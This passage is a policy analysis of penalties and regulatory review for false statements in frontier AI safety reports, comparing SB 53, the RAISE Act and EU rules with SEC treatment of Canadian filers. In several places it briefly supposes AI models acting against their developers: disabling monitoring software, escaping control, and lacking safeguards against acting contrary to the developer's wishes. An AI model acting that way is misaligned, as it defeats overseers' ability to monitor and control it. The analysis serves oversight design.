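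New York's legislature made a similar retreat. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The amendment cut both caps by nine-tenths, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, three months after signing the original Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

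### What the good-faith exception does to proof

Suppose a developer publishes the false statement "our model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon". The attorney general has to prove that the statement was false and that the error was material. The outcome then depends on what the developer knew and how carefully it tested.

If the developer's staff had seen contrary results before publication, the developer lacked good faith. If they honestly believed the statement but had tested the model only with its safety filters on, the developer acted in good faith, but a court could find the statement unreasonable. Those tests measured how well the filters worked and showed little about what a novice could do after getting around them. The exception requires both honesty and care, so in effect the ban punishes negligence.

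SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove the exception. Courts usually put that burden on the party who claims an exception, which would make sense here because the developer holds the test records. If the attorney general had to disprove good faith, she would need the developer's emails and laboratory notes before she could tell whether she had a case. A drafter can settle the point by writing "if the developer proves that". This would resemble the due diligence defence in securities law, except that the company itself can't use that defence under section 11.

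At a large company, the person who wrote a false statement may have believed it while a colleague had results that contradicted it. The three state laws don't specify whose good faith counts. A rule that considered only the writer's good faith would reward developers for keeping their report writers uninformed. A better rule would treat the developer as knowing whatever its safety staff knew or would have learned from a reasonable internal check before publication.

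The exception also judges a statement at the time the developer made it. If the statement was reasonable in March and new tests disprove it in June, SB 53's ban does not clearly require the developer to correct it, although repeating it in July would be a new statement. A host should require the developer to correct an accepted report within a fixed period after learning that it is wrong.

If a country accepts foreign reports, a developer could also argue that its statement was reasonable because it used the foreign authority's approved test. That should usually count in the developer's favour, since it had an official reason to trust the test. But it should not be conclusive, because a developer that knew the test missed a dangerous ability would have no honest basis for a confident claim.

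### When a redaction misleads

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents only where "necessary" to protect trade secrets, public safety or the other interests already described. New York and Illinois have the same rule. In 2025 the trade groups objected to having to justify redactions and wanted the law to exempt confidential material from disclosure. That exemption would have left readers unable to tell a safe model from one whose dangers the developer considered confidential.

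Most redactions don't mislead anyone. If a developer blacks out the name of a virus in a test description, readers know something is missing and can still understand the result. If it blacks out a whole table of results, readers learn less but still aren't misled.

The trouble starts when the hidden words change the meaning of the visible ones. Suppose the full report reads:

> The model gave no meaningful help to novices. It greatly shortened the work of trained biologists.

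The developer publishes the first sentence and redacts the second, labelling the redaction "technical detail withheld for public safety". The first sentence is true, but a reader will probably take it as the overall result. This is a half-truth, and the redaction rule does not expressly protect it from the ban on misleading statements. The developer might reply that it had a real safety reason for the redaction and disclosed that something was missing. The label undermines that defence because it describes a major finding as a detail.

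A drafter could prevent the dispute by requiring a developer that redacts a qualification either to replace it with a safe summary or to redact any sentence that would mislead without it. For example, the summary "The results for trained biologists were less favourable" would give an attacker nothing useful.

SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a special right to read the redacted text, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers unless the developer had already filed the full report confidentially.

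### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty under any of these rules for a false statement in an AI safety report, but this is weak evidence about how the rules will work. California's ban had been in force for less than a year, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. New York's Act had not yet taken effect, and the first duty with a date in Illinois's engrossed text, a registration requirement, begins in January 2027.

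The most specific public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI lacked safeguards that the framework required at that level to keep the model from acting against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI disputed this, saying its framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods.

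This was mainly an allegation that OpenAI broke its framework, which SB 53 makes a separate violation with no good-faith exception. If the attorney general instead accused a developer of falsely claiming to comply, the developer could argue that it had interpreted an ambiguous framework honestly and reasonably. Because developers write their own frameworks, this defence gives them a reason to write vaguely. The rule's drafters could address this by requiring courts to interpret ambiguous promises against the developer that wrote them.

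An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation does not establish that anyone deceived consumers, and the official who confirmed this one didn't identify a false statement in a safety report.

The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, gives a better idea of the agency's powers. The FTC accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons. Evolv settled without paying a fine, but had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC could protect customers who had relied on the claims, but a similar settlement would do little to deter a developer from making false statements that endanger people who are not its customers.

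### Whether the penalty is large enough

The following example uses invented figures. A developer has annual revenue of $20 billion. Honest testing would delay its new model by a month, and launching without that delay is worth an extra $100 million in profit. It can avoid the delay by falsely reporting that it finished the tests. It expects a 20% chance that the attorney general will discover the lie, prove it and win the maximum penalty. Under California's cap for one violation, the expected penalty is:

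0.20 × $1 million = $200,000

The gain is 500 times larger. To cancel it, the penalty would have to be:

$100 million ÷ 0.20 = $500 million

Better detection alone can't close this gap. If the state caught every lie, the developer would pay $1 million and keep $99 million. The attorney general could perhaps treat ten false sentences as ten violations, but that would raise the penalty only to $10 million.

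The European maximum for this developer would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. At the same 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $120 million, slightly more than the gain. At those odds, a 3% cap deters only lies worth less than 0.6% of a year's revenue, or about two days' sales.

These sums leave out much of what a company would weigh. A company that lies publicly about safety could lose customers and staff, and if it is listed, its shareholders might sue. It might also worry about the harm an unsafe launch could do. But courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, and a company short of money might value a month's lead at far more than $100 million. The calculation gives reason to doubt that California's cap alone would deter a profitable lie, but it is not a forecast that developers will lie.

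The chance of detecting a false statement depends heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report violations, including false statements, to the attorney general. The legislature removed contractors from this protection late in the process, so the law does not protect outside testers and auditors who report what they found. Restoring protection for contractors would raise the chance of detection at little public cost.

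### Choices for the drafter

**Fault.** Strict liability works well for facts that a developer can check, such as whether it ran a test, on which version of the model, and how many times, but it works badly for predictions. Experts disagree about how much a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner, and a developer liable for every wrong estimate would write only that it "cannot rule out" a danger, which would tell readers less. A drafter can make developers liable for factual errors while protecting honest and reasonable estimates. Penalties can be small for innocent factual mistakes and large for deliberate lies, and California's July 2025 penalty tiers were a sound start on this.

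Letting only the attorney general sue would prevent many private claims and limit how often courts order developers to hand over dangerous technical details. But enforcement would then depend on one office's budget, expertise and politics. Private suits would add enforcers, though it is unclear who should be able to bring them or what the damages would be when a false report has not yet injured anyone.

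The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, but the law preserves remedies under other laws, so a customer who lost money might try to sue under the state's general unfair competition law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm their models cause. A moderate option would leave penalties to public officials but let people injured by a model use a proven false statement as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim.

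A penalty cap set as a fixed sum is easy to understand, but it is severe for a small developer and trivial for a large one. A cap based on turnover grows with the company, but could expose a conglomerate to an enormous fine over a small AI division. When a model caused serious harm, SB 1047 would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, rising to 30% for repeat violations. For a model with a $1 billion computing bill, the first penalty could reach $100 million. This cap grows with the size of the project and works for a developer with no revenue, but it would shrink if training became cheaper, even if the models remained dangerous.

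When the host accepts a foreign report, it also has to consider what the home authority can collect. If both authorities fine the developer for the same false statement, the total may be excessive. The host could subtract from its own fine any foreign fine the developer has already paid.

**Personal certification.** Officers of a Canadian company must sign certificates for its Form 40-F, but none of the three state laws requires an executive to sign the safety report. A named signer would have a personal reason to ask whether the tests took place, and a fine too small to matter to the company could matter to her. She would probably demand similar assurances from her staff, which would take time but also produce a record of who knew what. The certificate should cover facts within her knowledge, because few people could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe.

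New York and Illinois require large developers to give the state a statement of their ownership and contacts, and can charge them $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in it. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the Illinois version. A much higher daily charge would suit false statements left uncorrected in safety reports, because the amount owed would rise for as long as people relied on the error.

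A basic clause for accepted reports might read:

> A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement in a safety report it files under this Act, including a report prepared for a foreign authority. A statement is material if a reasonable safety official would consider it important in judging the model's risks or safeguards. A developer is not liable for an estimate or opinion if it proves that it held the view honestly and on reasonable grounds.

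The clause covers every subject in the report, including those outside the host's definition of catastrophic risk.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel or punish speech. A developer could argue that a safety-report law does both, because it requires the developer to publish its views on a disputed scientific question and lets the state fine the developer if officials consider those views misleading. To avoid a fine, the developer may repeat whatever the attorney general seems to believe.

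Court decisions give this argument some force. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring certain pregnancy clinics to post notices. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children, partly because it forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer would argue that a duty to assess catastrophic risk is similar.

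The state has a good reply on factual disclosures. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have given governments more room to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The number of tests a developer ran fits this category, but its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe fits less easily. The duty to publish forecasts is therefore more vulnerable to challenge than the duty to publish results.

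The penalty for lying is easier to defend under the First Amendment than the duty to report. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, but the main opinion distinguished it from laws against fraud and lying to government officials. Filing a false test result with a regulator closely resembles lying to a government official. The exception for honest and reasonable statements also leaves room for scientific disagreement.

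SB 53's ban is more open to legal challenge because it covers any statement about catastrophic risk to any audience. An executive who told a newspaper that fears of AI disasters were overblown would be taking part in a public debate, but the ban as written might cover her if her company's own tests supported those fears. A host that limits the ban to reports filed with it could not punish some misleading interviews, but it could still punish lies in the foreign reports it accepts, and its rule would be more likely to survive in court.

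## Deciding which accepted documents to review

A host that bans false statements still has to find them. The SEC leaves most of the review of Canadian prospectuses to Canadian regulators, and generally gives MJDS filings "no review" status unless its staff suspect a problem. When a company sells shares in both countries at once, its American registration takes effect on filing unless the company marks it as preliminary, according to the B.C. Securities Commission (BCSC) guide.

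The SEC also timed registration so that a Canadian regulator could read the prospectus first. A company that sells only in the United States must choose a province to review its prospectus. Its registration takes effect about a week after filing, or sooner if the province clears the document. Bloomenthal and Wolff explain that the week gives Canadian authorities time for their review. An AI regulator could similarly accept a report at once if the foreign authority has read it, and otherwise spend a week or two reading it.

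Canadian regulators made a similar choice about American documents. They monitor each filing for compliance with the system's specific requirements, but review its substance only in the "unusual case" where they suspect a problem or see other special circumstances, according to the companion policy on the BCSC's website. Otherwise they rely on whatever review is customary in the United States, which may be none. Large, established American companies can register securities on a form that takes effect automatically, before the SEC's staff read it. Ivanov, Pessin and Sheen (2025), in *Counts of Reporting Issuers Subject to the Securities Act of 1933*, counted 2,381 such companies in 2023. A Canadian could therefore buy securities under a prospectus whose substance no regulator in either country had yet reviewed. Anyone drafting a rule that accepts foreign documents without review should find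 out how much the home authority reviews them in practice.

### What the SEC can do after filing

The SEC can still raise questions or objections later, usually in a *comment letter* that its staff write after reading the filing. The company must reply and may have to amend the document, and the SEC publishes the correspondence after the review ends. Parker Poe's *Recent SEC Comment Letter Trends* (2017) reports that reviews of American companies' filings took 38 days on average, down from 62 in 2013.

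Comment letters also help when a company leaves out a subject entirely, a problem that liability rules handle badly. After *Macquarie*, investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because the gold-mining company never mentioned its dam. But if the SEC's staff ask about the dam, the company has to make a statement about it, and federal law punishes lying in the answer. An AI regulator that noticed a gap in a foreign report could also ask about the missing subject, without requiring every developer to cover it.

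On every MJDS registration form except Form F-7, the Canadian company promises to have representatives answer SEC staff's questions, in person or by telephone, and to supply promptly any information the staff request about the securities. SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to make a similar promise, so a host that wants answers should make one a condition of accepting the report.

The SEC can also suspend a registration under Section 8 of the Securities Act by issuing a *stop order*. It can do this, after notice and a hearing, if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. While the SEC is deciding, it may demand the company's books and papers, and a refusal to cooperate is also a ground for the order.

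Under the MJDS a stop order will often come too late, because the registration takes effect on filing and the company may sell all its shares within days. Bloomenthal and Wolff thought an order at that stage might do little except alert buyers that they could sue. If the order came while dealers still had to give buyers a prospectus, it would also stop most dealers from trading the shares. American holders would then in practice have to sell in Canada.

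A similar order would work better against some AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can suspend access months after release. But it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), so the host should read reports on downloadable models before release. The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine developers that refuse. SB 53 gives no California official an equivalent power.

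### The duty to review every three years

The no-review default applies to offerings. For annual reports and other disclosures, section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years. The SEC's manual confirms that this includes MJDS companies.

Section 408 also lists what the SEC must consider when it schedules reviews. The factors include whether a company has restated its results, how large it is, how volatile its share price is, and whether its operations significantly affect part of the economy. The SEC may add factors of its own.

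In practice, large companies get more letters. Parker Poe looked at the SEC's largest category of American companies, those with at least $700 million of shares in outsiders' hands. Over five years they accounted for about 56% of the reviews that led to comment letters, but only 29% of annual reports on Form 10-K, the ordinary American form. For each report filed, they were therefore about three times as likely as other companies to receive comments:

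(56 ÷ 29) ÷ (44 ÷ 71) ≈ 3.1

Large companies also tend to have more complicated accounts, which may explain part of the difference.

### Sixty letters to Canadian companies

The best evidence on how the SEC reviews MJDS companies comes from the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, which analysed 60 comment letters on Form 40-F that the SEC had released since January 2016. The letters run to late 2017, so the SEC sent about 30 a year. *Trends in the Foreign Private Issuer Population 2003-2023* (Avila and Nilsson, 2024) reports that between 115 and 167 companies filed on Form 40-F in each fiscal year it covers. The SEC therefore sent roughly 18 to 26 letters a year for every 100 companies.

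Nine companies received letters in both years, so the 60 letters probably went to 51 companies, or between 31% and 44% of the filers over two years. The share that the SEC reviewed must be higher, because staff don't send comments when they find nothing to ask about. If the SEC had reviewed only a third of the companies each year, the minimum pace under section 408, it would have done between 38 and 56 reviews a year, and more than half of them would have led to a letter.

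Nobody seems to have published a similar count of letters for 2023 to 2026, so the rate may have changed. The number of companies has not changed much. Ivanov and colleagues counted 155 for calendar year 2023, close to the 146 for the fiscal year. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates about 175 filings of the form a year, but that includes filings made to register securities. With about 150 companies, section 408 requires around 50 reviews a year.

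Answering a comment letter adds work to a form that the SEC estimates already takes about 431 hours to prepare, including 108 hours by the company itself and the rest by outside help. Critics of retained liability could fairly count this as another burden that acceptance didn't remove, although the SEC would have to do the same periodic review if a listed Canadian company filed ordinary American forms, and its staff would find more to question in those.

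Of the 60 letters, 42 contained questions about financial disclosures, including the accounts, the audit report and management's discussion of the results. Thirteen contained questions about technical disclosures by mining or oil and gas companies, eight about officers' certifications or internal controls, and seven about business in sanctioned countries, usually Sudan and Syria. Some letters covered more than one subject.

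### What the staff caught by reading

Many of the mistakes were simple. Six letters pointed out technical faults in audit reports, such as a missing signature or date, and four pointed out faults in certifications or in reports on internal controls. Two raised a more serious contradiction, where a company disclosed that its internal financial controls were ineffective but concluded that its disclosure controls worked.

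The SEC's staff also compared filings with what companies said elsewhere. In one letter, the staff asked why managers on an earnings call had praised improvements in internal controls when the company's Form 40-F reported no material change in them. In several letters about sanctioned countries, the staff followed up on business activities that companies had described on their websites.

In ten letters, SEC staff commented on mining disclosures. In some, they asked for the technical reports and studies behind a company's statements. In others, they alleged that companies had broken NI 43-101, Canada's standard for technical disclosure about mines. A Canadian company must follow that standard to be exempt from the SEC's mining guide, so American staff were judging compliance with a Canadian rule. An AI regulator that accepts foreign reports would also need staff who understand the foreign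 rules.

These letters can show what the SEC's staff notice, but they are poor evidence of how well staff detect fraud. Staff use the letters to ask questions, and the company may have good answers. Nobody knows how many false statements the staff read without suspicion. The SEC also investigates suspected fraud separately, usually in private, so its most serious cases may not appear in the letters.

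Suppose the gold-mining company produced 120,000 ounces but claims 200,000 in its annual report, on its website and on its earnings call. Comparing the three statements would not expose the false figure, but checking the accounts might. At $1,500 an ounce, 200,000 ounces would sell for $300 million and 120,000 for $180 million, so the staff would have reason to question reported sales of $180 million. If the company had falsified its sales too, the staff would probably need the refinery's receipts or an employee willing to talk.

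The SEC also tended to send letters to similar companies around the same time. It sent all of its letters to banks in March 2017, and eight of its ten letters on mining disclosures between June and December of that year. Staff may have been reviewing similar companies' disclosures together, which makes an unusual claim easier to spot. An AI regulator could likewise review every developer's tests for biological risks together.

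### Choosing which AI reports to investigate

The SEC has to be selective because 8,351 companies and other issuers filed annual reports with it in 2023. Far fewer companies build frontier AI models, so an AI regulator with a few qualified staff could probably read every accepted safety report to check for missing subjects and contradictions. It could then select only some reports for the expensive work of demanding test records, interviewing employees and testing the model again.

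An incident that conflicts with a developer's report should prompt a review. If the developer reports that its model could not disable monitoring software and the model later does so, the regulator should ask when the developer first saw this behaviour. The regulator should also ask questions if an employee makes a credible complaint or an outside laboratory gets a markedly different result. It should do the same if the foreign authority opens an investigation or stops reading reports, as Canada stopped reviewing rights circulars in 2015.

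The regulator should also compare the report with the developer's sales material, its statements to investors and its reports to other governments. A developer might advertise that its model finds software flaws faster than experts, but tell a regulator that the model gives hackers little help. Both statements could be honest if the developer had tested an earlier version, or tested the model without the tools its customers use. The regulator would still have reason to ask about the contradiction, and may have grounds for a penalty depending on the answer.

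The law could require the regulator to issue a written decision, with reasons, on each credible complaint. If the regulator had to review every complaint in full, competitors and campaigners could overwhelm a small office. But if it could ignore any complaint, it might ignore those about politically powerful companies.

Complaints and contradictions won't expose a consistent lie that nobody reports, so the regulator also needs to check some claims at random. Suppose a safety report contains 40 factual claims, four of them false, and the regulator demands the records behind five claims chosen at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the false ones is:

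1 − (35 × 34 × 33 × 32) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 43%

If the regulator checks ten claims, the chance of including a lie rises to about 70%. But if the report contains only one lie, a sample of five will include it 12.5% of the time. The regulator should therefore always check the few claims that matter most to the model's safety, and sample from the rest. It will catch a lie only if the records show that the claim is false.

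A three-year cycle would be too slow for AI. A developer that releases four models a year would publish a dozen reports in that time, and might withdraw some of the models before anyone examined them. It would be better to check each developer once a year, on a date it can't predict, so that it doesn't tidy its records just for the inspection.

A clause on review might read:

> A developer that files an accepted report must answer the Office's written questions within 20 working days, supply the records behind any statement in the report, and keep the tested version of the model for three years. The Office may review any accepted report and must examine some of each developer's records every year. If it receives credible evidence that a report is false or misleading, it must decide within 30 days whether to investigate, and must record its reasons.

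### Who can check a safety report now

The powers in this clause go beyond what any American state has today. The European Union has most of them.

| Check | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU requests for documents and information | The Commission, through its AI Office | The developer chooses what to hand over, though it risks a fine for false answers |
| EU evaluations of a model | The AI Office, or independent experts it appoints | Mainly for cases where documents are not enough or the office suspects a systemic risk |
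| California's incident reports | Developers and members of the public, who report to the Office of Emergency Services | Something must already have gone wrong |
| California's whistleblower channel | Safety staff, who can go to the attorney general | No protection for contractors |
| Illinois's audits | Auditors | They begin in 2028 |
| California's registry of AI auditors, from 2026 | Anyone looking for an auditor | Listing an auditor doesn't make a developer hire one |
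| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the companies | The companies' pledges are voluntary |

The EU's power to evaluate models matters most, because it doesn't depend on the developer's test results. The AI Office can ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also act on an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Such an alert resembles the SEC's "reason to believe" but comes from people with the expertise to spot a technical problem. There is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use these powers.

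In California, information that could show a safety report is false goes to two different offices. If a model escapes its developer's control, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident report. An employee who knows that the developer saw the same behaviour in testing can tell the attorney general. Each office might then have only half the evidence that the safety report was false. SB 53 allows both offices to pass the reports they receive to other state agencies, but a law accepting foreign safety reports should require them to share anything that contradicts one. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, but the state won't necessarily learn of those concerns.

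In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These evaluators could see failed tests and unreleased models that other outsiders would not. They would be much more useful to a host regulator if they could report a false statement without the company's permission. A host could review a developer's report more lightly only if the evaluators had that right, which would give the company a reason to keep its pledge.

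### Lies that leave no public trace

Selective review may work worse for AI than for securities because financial lies tend to come out. A mining company that reports gold it never produced will eventually run short of cash, and its refinery and bank hold records that contradict its accounts. Short sellers also have a reason to look for such lies, because they profit when a share price falls.

A false safety claim can go undetected much longer. Suppose a developer falsely reports that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons. If nobody with the necessary skill and intent tries to build one, the public will see no sign that the report is false. For the rarest and worst risks, the first incident report could describe the catastrophe that the safety report should have helped to prevent. A host that reviewed safety reports only after receiving an incident report would have almost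 no check on these claims.

The objection is weaker for claims about what the developer did. If a developer reports that outside biologists ran 300 trials, there should be contracts, payments, computer logs and biologists who remember the work. The public can't see these records, but a regulator with the power to demand them could find out whether the trials happened.

Claims about what a model can do are in one respect easier to check than a mining company's accounts. A year of mining can't be repeated, but an evaluator can rerun a test on the same model if the developer has kept that version and its settings. If the evaluator then finds a dangerous ability that the report said the model lacked, the report was probably wrong, though the developer may not have known. The report could still be false if the evaluator finds nothing, because a determined attacker might use better methods.

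Reports on models in internal use are the hardest to check, because customers and academics can't test the models and the developer may never mention them in public. Only employees, embedded evaluators or officials with access to the company's systems are likely to contradict what it reports. The host should therefore examine the records behind every report on internal use, rather than wait for a complaint or rely on random sampling.

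## Reaching a foreign company and its evidence

The records that would expose a false statement in an accepted document are often abroad, along with the people who wrote it and the money that would pay a penalty. To punish the gold-mining company for its false output figure, the SEC has to deliver legal papers to it in Canada, obtain the mine's logs, question the finance director, and collect whatever a court awards. The MJDS makes it easy to deliver the papers. For the rest, the SEC depends heavily on Canadian regulators and courts, and on the company's wish to keep selling shares to Americans.

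### An agent in the United States

A lawsuit starts with *service of process*, the formal delivery of court papers to the defendant. Serving a company in Canada normally means using an international treaty, which can take months and leaves room for disputes over whether the papers were delivered properly. The SEC avoids these problems with its four-page *Form F-X* (2022), in which the Canadian company names an agent in the United States and agrees that delivery to the agent is as valid as delivery to the company in person.

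The agent can receive subpoenas and other papers in any SEC investigation or administrative proceeding. The appointment also covers civil suits in American courts over the offering, the shares the company reports on in Form 40-F, or any trade in those shares. Private investors who sue can therefore also serve papers on the company through the agent.

A company that uses Form F-10 or Form 40-F must keep an agent until six years after it stops reporting to the SEC. If the mining company stops in June 2030, it needs one until June 2036. Investors have at most five years from a violation to sue under Rule 10b-5, so the company will still have an agent if they sue over its last annual report. If the agent resigns or the company dismisses it, the company must appoint another and file an amended form. The agent also signs the form, so the company can't name a law firm that never agreed. The SEC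 estimates that the form takes two hours to complete, which makes it one of the least burdensome parts of retained liability.

A company doesn't have to file the form for a rights offering on Form F-7. When a company does file it, the form binds only the company, so an investor who wants to sue the finance director or the engineer who certified the reserves may still have to serve them in Canada. Delivering a subpoena also doesn't guarantee that the SEC will get the mine's logs. If the company ignores the subpoena, the SEC can ask an American court to enforce it, but the court can't send anyone to search an office in Vancouver.

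### Evidence from Canadian regulators

Breeden called the SEC's agreements with Canada on sharing investigative information "just as important" as American antifraud law. The main agreement is the SEC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1988) with the securities commissions of Ontario, Quebec and British Columbia.

Suppose the SEC suspects that the mining company's output figure is false. It writes to the British Columbia commission, describing the matter, the evidence it wants, the American law involved and, if it knows, who has the evidence. The commission can then share its own files, require the company to hand over the logs, and take the finance director's testimony under oath. An SEC lawyer may attend and, if the commission agrees, question the director. The director keeps all the rights of a witness under British Columbia law.

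Under the memorandum, the SEC only needs to show that the evidence would help determine whether someone broke American law. The conduct doesn't also have to be illegal in Canada. This is essential when a host country accepts documents written to another country's rules, because a company can follow those rules and still tell the host country's readers a half-truth.

Each regulator also promised to make reasonable efforts to tell the other, without being asked, about anything it discovers that suggests a breach of the other's law. The SEC reads few Canadian prospectuses, so a tip from the regulator that does read them could be more useful than the right to ask questions.

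These promises have limits. The memorandum is a statement of intent, so the SEC can't sue a Canadian commission for breaking it. A commission may refuse a request on grounds of public interest, but must discuss the refusal if the SEC asks. The SEC may use the evidence for the purpose it gave in its request and for related proceedings, including a criminal prosecution, but must consult the commission before using it for anything else. It must generally keep the evidence confidential and return the documents when the case ends. It may still seek evidence in Canada by other means if it asks the Canadian regulator first, gives notice and acts with "moderation and restraint". Any regulator can leave on 30 days' notice, but requests already under way continue.

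Canadian courts had to decide whether the commissions could lawfully obtain evidence for the SEC, as they had agreed to do. When the British Columbia commission demanded records from a brokerage, Global Securities, on the SEC's behalf, the firm refused. The province's Court of Appeal ruled that the commission had exceeded its powers, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision in 2000 (Investment Executive's *BCSC wins right to act on behalf of U.S. regulator*). In a later case, Beaudette objected to giving Alberta's commission information that it might share with the SEC. The Alberta courts rejected his challenge, and one of them held that effective enforcement requires such cooperation between the two countries (Mondaq's *Court Upholds Securities Commission's Power to Compel and Share Evidence*).

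In 2010, Quebec's regulator, the AMF, published a further agreement with the SEC on supervising firms. It left in force both the 1988 memorandum and a broader information-sharing agreement among members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' worldwide association. IOSCO's newer, enhanced agreement commits members to help each other compel testimony under oath and freeze funds, according to Mondaq's *OSC Enters Into IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU on Cooperation and Information Exchange*. The SEC, Ontario and British Columbia have signed it, and Alberta joined in July 2019 (Mondaq's *Alberta Securities Commission Signs Enhanced Memorandum of Understanding*).

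### Collecting a judgment in Canada

The cover warning about people and assets abroad is there because investors may win in court and collect nothing. It applies to officers, directors, underwriters and experts as well as the company. An American court can order the mining company to pay $40 million, but if its only American asset is a bank account holding $2 million, the investors have to ask a Canadian court for the rest.

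Canadian courts generally enforce a foreign money judgment for ordinary damages if the dispute had a real and substantial connection with the place where the foreign court sits. Filing a prospectus in Washington and appointing an agent there would help to prove that connection for the company, but it may be harder to prove for an engineer who never left Canada.

Courts in Canada, as in most countries, traditionally refuse to enforce another state's fines. A March 2000 decision of the British Columbia Supreme Court reduced this problem. Robert Cosby, an American, arrived in Canada with more than $160,000 in cash, and customs agents discovered that the SEC had won a fraud judgment against him for almost $800,000. The Canadian police seized the cash, and the SEC went to court for it. Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication, reported that the decision would make it easier for American regulators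 to enforce fraud judgments in Canada. A drafter should still not assume that a foreign court will collect a pure penalty, as opposed to money the defendant gained by fraud.

### Where the investor bought the shares

American law also limits which investors can sue. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, alleging that managers of the bank's Florida mortgage subsidiary had inflated the subsidiary's value. The Court dismissed the case even though some of the alleged deception took place in Florida. It held that section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, applies only to securities listed on American exchanges and to other securities bought or sold in the United States.

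Many MJDS companies list their shares in both Toronto and New York. The federal appeals court in New York held in *City of Pontiac v. UBS* (2014) that an American listing doesn't let investors who bought on a foreign exchange sue under Rule 10b-5. Suppose two neighbours in Chicago read the same false figure in the mining company's Form 40-F and buy shares the same morning, one through a broker who buys in New York and the other through a broker who buys in Toronto. Only the first can sue under Rule 10b-5, and the second has to rely on Canadian law.

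Less than a month after *Morrison*, Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act that gave courts power to hear cases brought by the SEC or the Justice Department, but not by private investors, in two situations. The first is conduct in the United States that amounts to "significant steps in furtherance of the violation", even if the trades took place abroad and only foreigners lost money. The second is conduct abroad with a "foreseeable substantial effect" in the United States (quoted in freewritings.law, 2019).

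Congress made a drafting mistake that legislators writing AI laws could easily repeat. It put the new test in the sections on which cases courts may hear, although the Supreme Court had just explained that the reach of section 10(b) depends on what conduct the statute prohibits. Defendants could therefore argue that courts now had the power to hear cases about conduct that was still legal. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *SEC v. Scoville* (2019), a case about an internet advertising company's alleged Ponzi scheme. The court relied on Congress's evident intent, according to NYU's *Tenth Circuit Affirms SEC's Extraterritorial Reach* (2019). The evidence of that intent included the amendment's title, "Strengthening Enforcement by the Commission", and statements by the legislator who drafted it. But only two of the three judges joined that ruling, and they decided the case on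 conduct inside the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Tenth Circuit Extends SEC's Geographic Reach* (2019) notes that this left open whether the SEC can act when both the misconduct and the trades are entirely foreign.

The SEC seldom needs this test against an MJDS company, because the company files its statements in Washington and usually has shares trading in New York. An AI regulator may need something like it more often. A limit based on where someone bought a product would exclude most of the people a false safety report endangers, so a limit based on where the harm could occur would be better. The drafter should put that limit in the ban on false statements, not in a section about the courts.

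### Penn West

Penn West Petroleum, an oil producer in Calgary, filed its annual reports on Form 40-F and had shares listed in Toronto and New York. Investors watched its operating costs closely because they were among the highest in the industry. In its report filed on 7 March 2014, the company put its 2013 operating costs at C$853 million, down from C$1.019 billion, and attributed the drop to asset sales, staff cuts and other savings.

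The SEC's *Complaint* (2017) alleged that much of the reduction came from false accounting. Managers moved some everyday expenses into the accounts for long-term investment, where they appeared as assets, and others into the account for royalties paid to landowners. They also used leftover sums set aside in earlier periods to make current costs look smaller. These practices contributed to a 20% understatement of operating costs for 2013. Staff called the main practice "reclass to capital", and the SEC (2017) alleged that these transfers often matched the company's internal target to the dollar.

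The SEC charged the company and three finance managers with fraud under sections 10(b) and 17(a), and with reporting and record-keeping violations. It also accused the former chief financial officer of signing false certificates. In November 2017 the company agreed to pay $8.5 million and accepted a court order against further violations, according to the SEC's *Court Orders Oil and Gas Company to Pay Penalties for Accounting Fraud* (2017). In April 2020 the former chief financial officer settled for a $100,000 penalty and repayment of C$54,755 to the company, and a former vice president settled for a $55,000 penalty. Neither admitted the allegations (SEC 2020).

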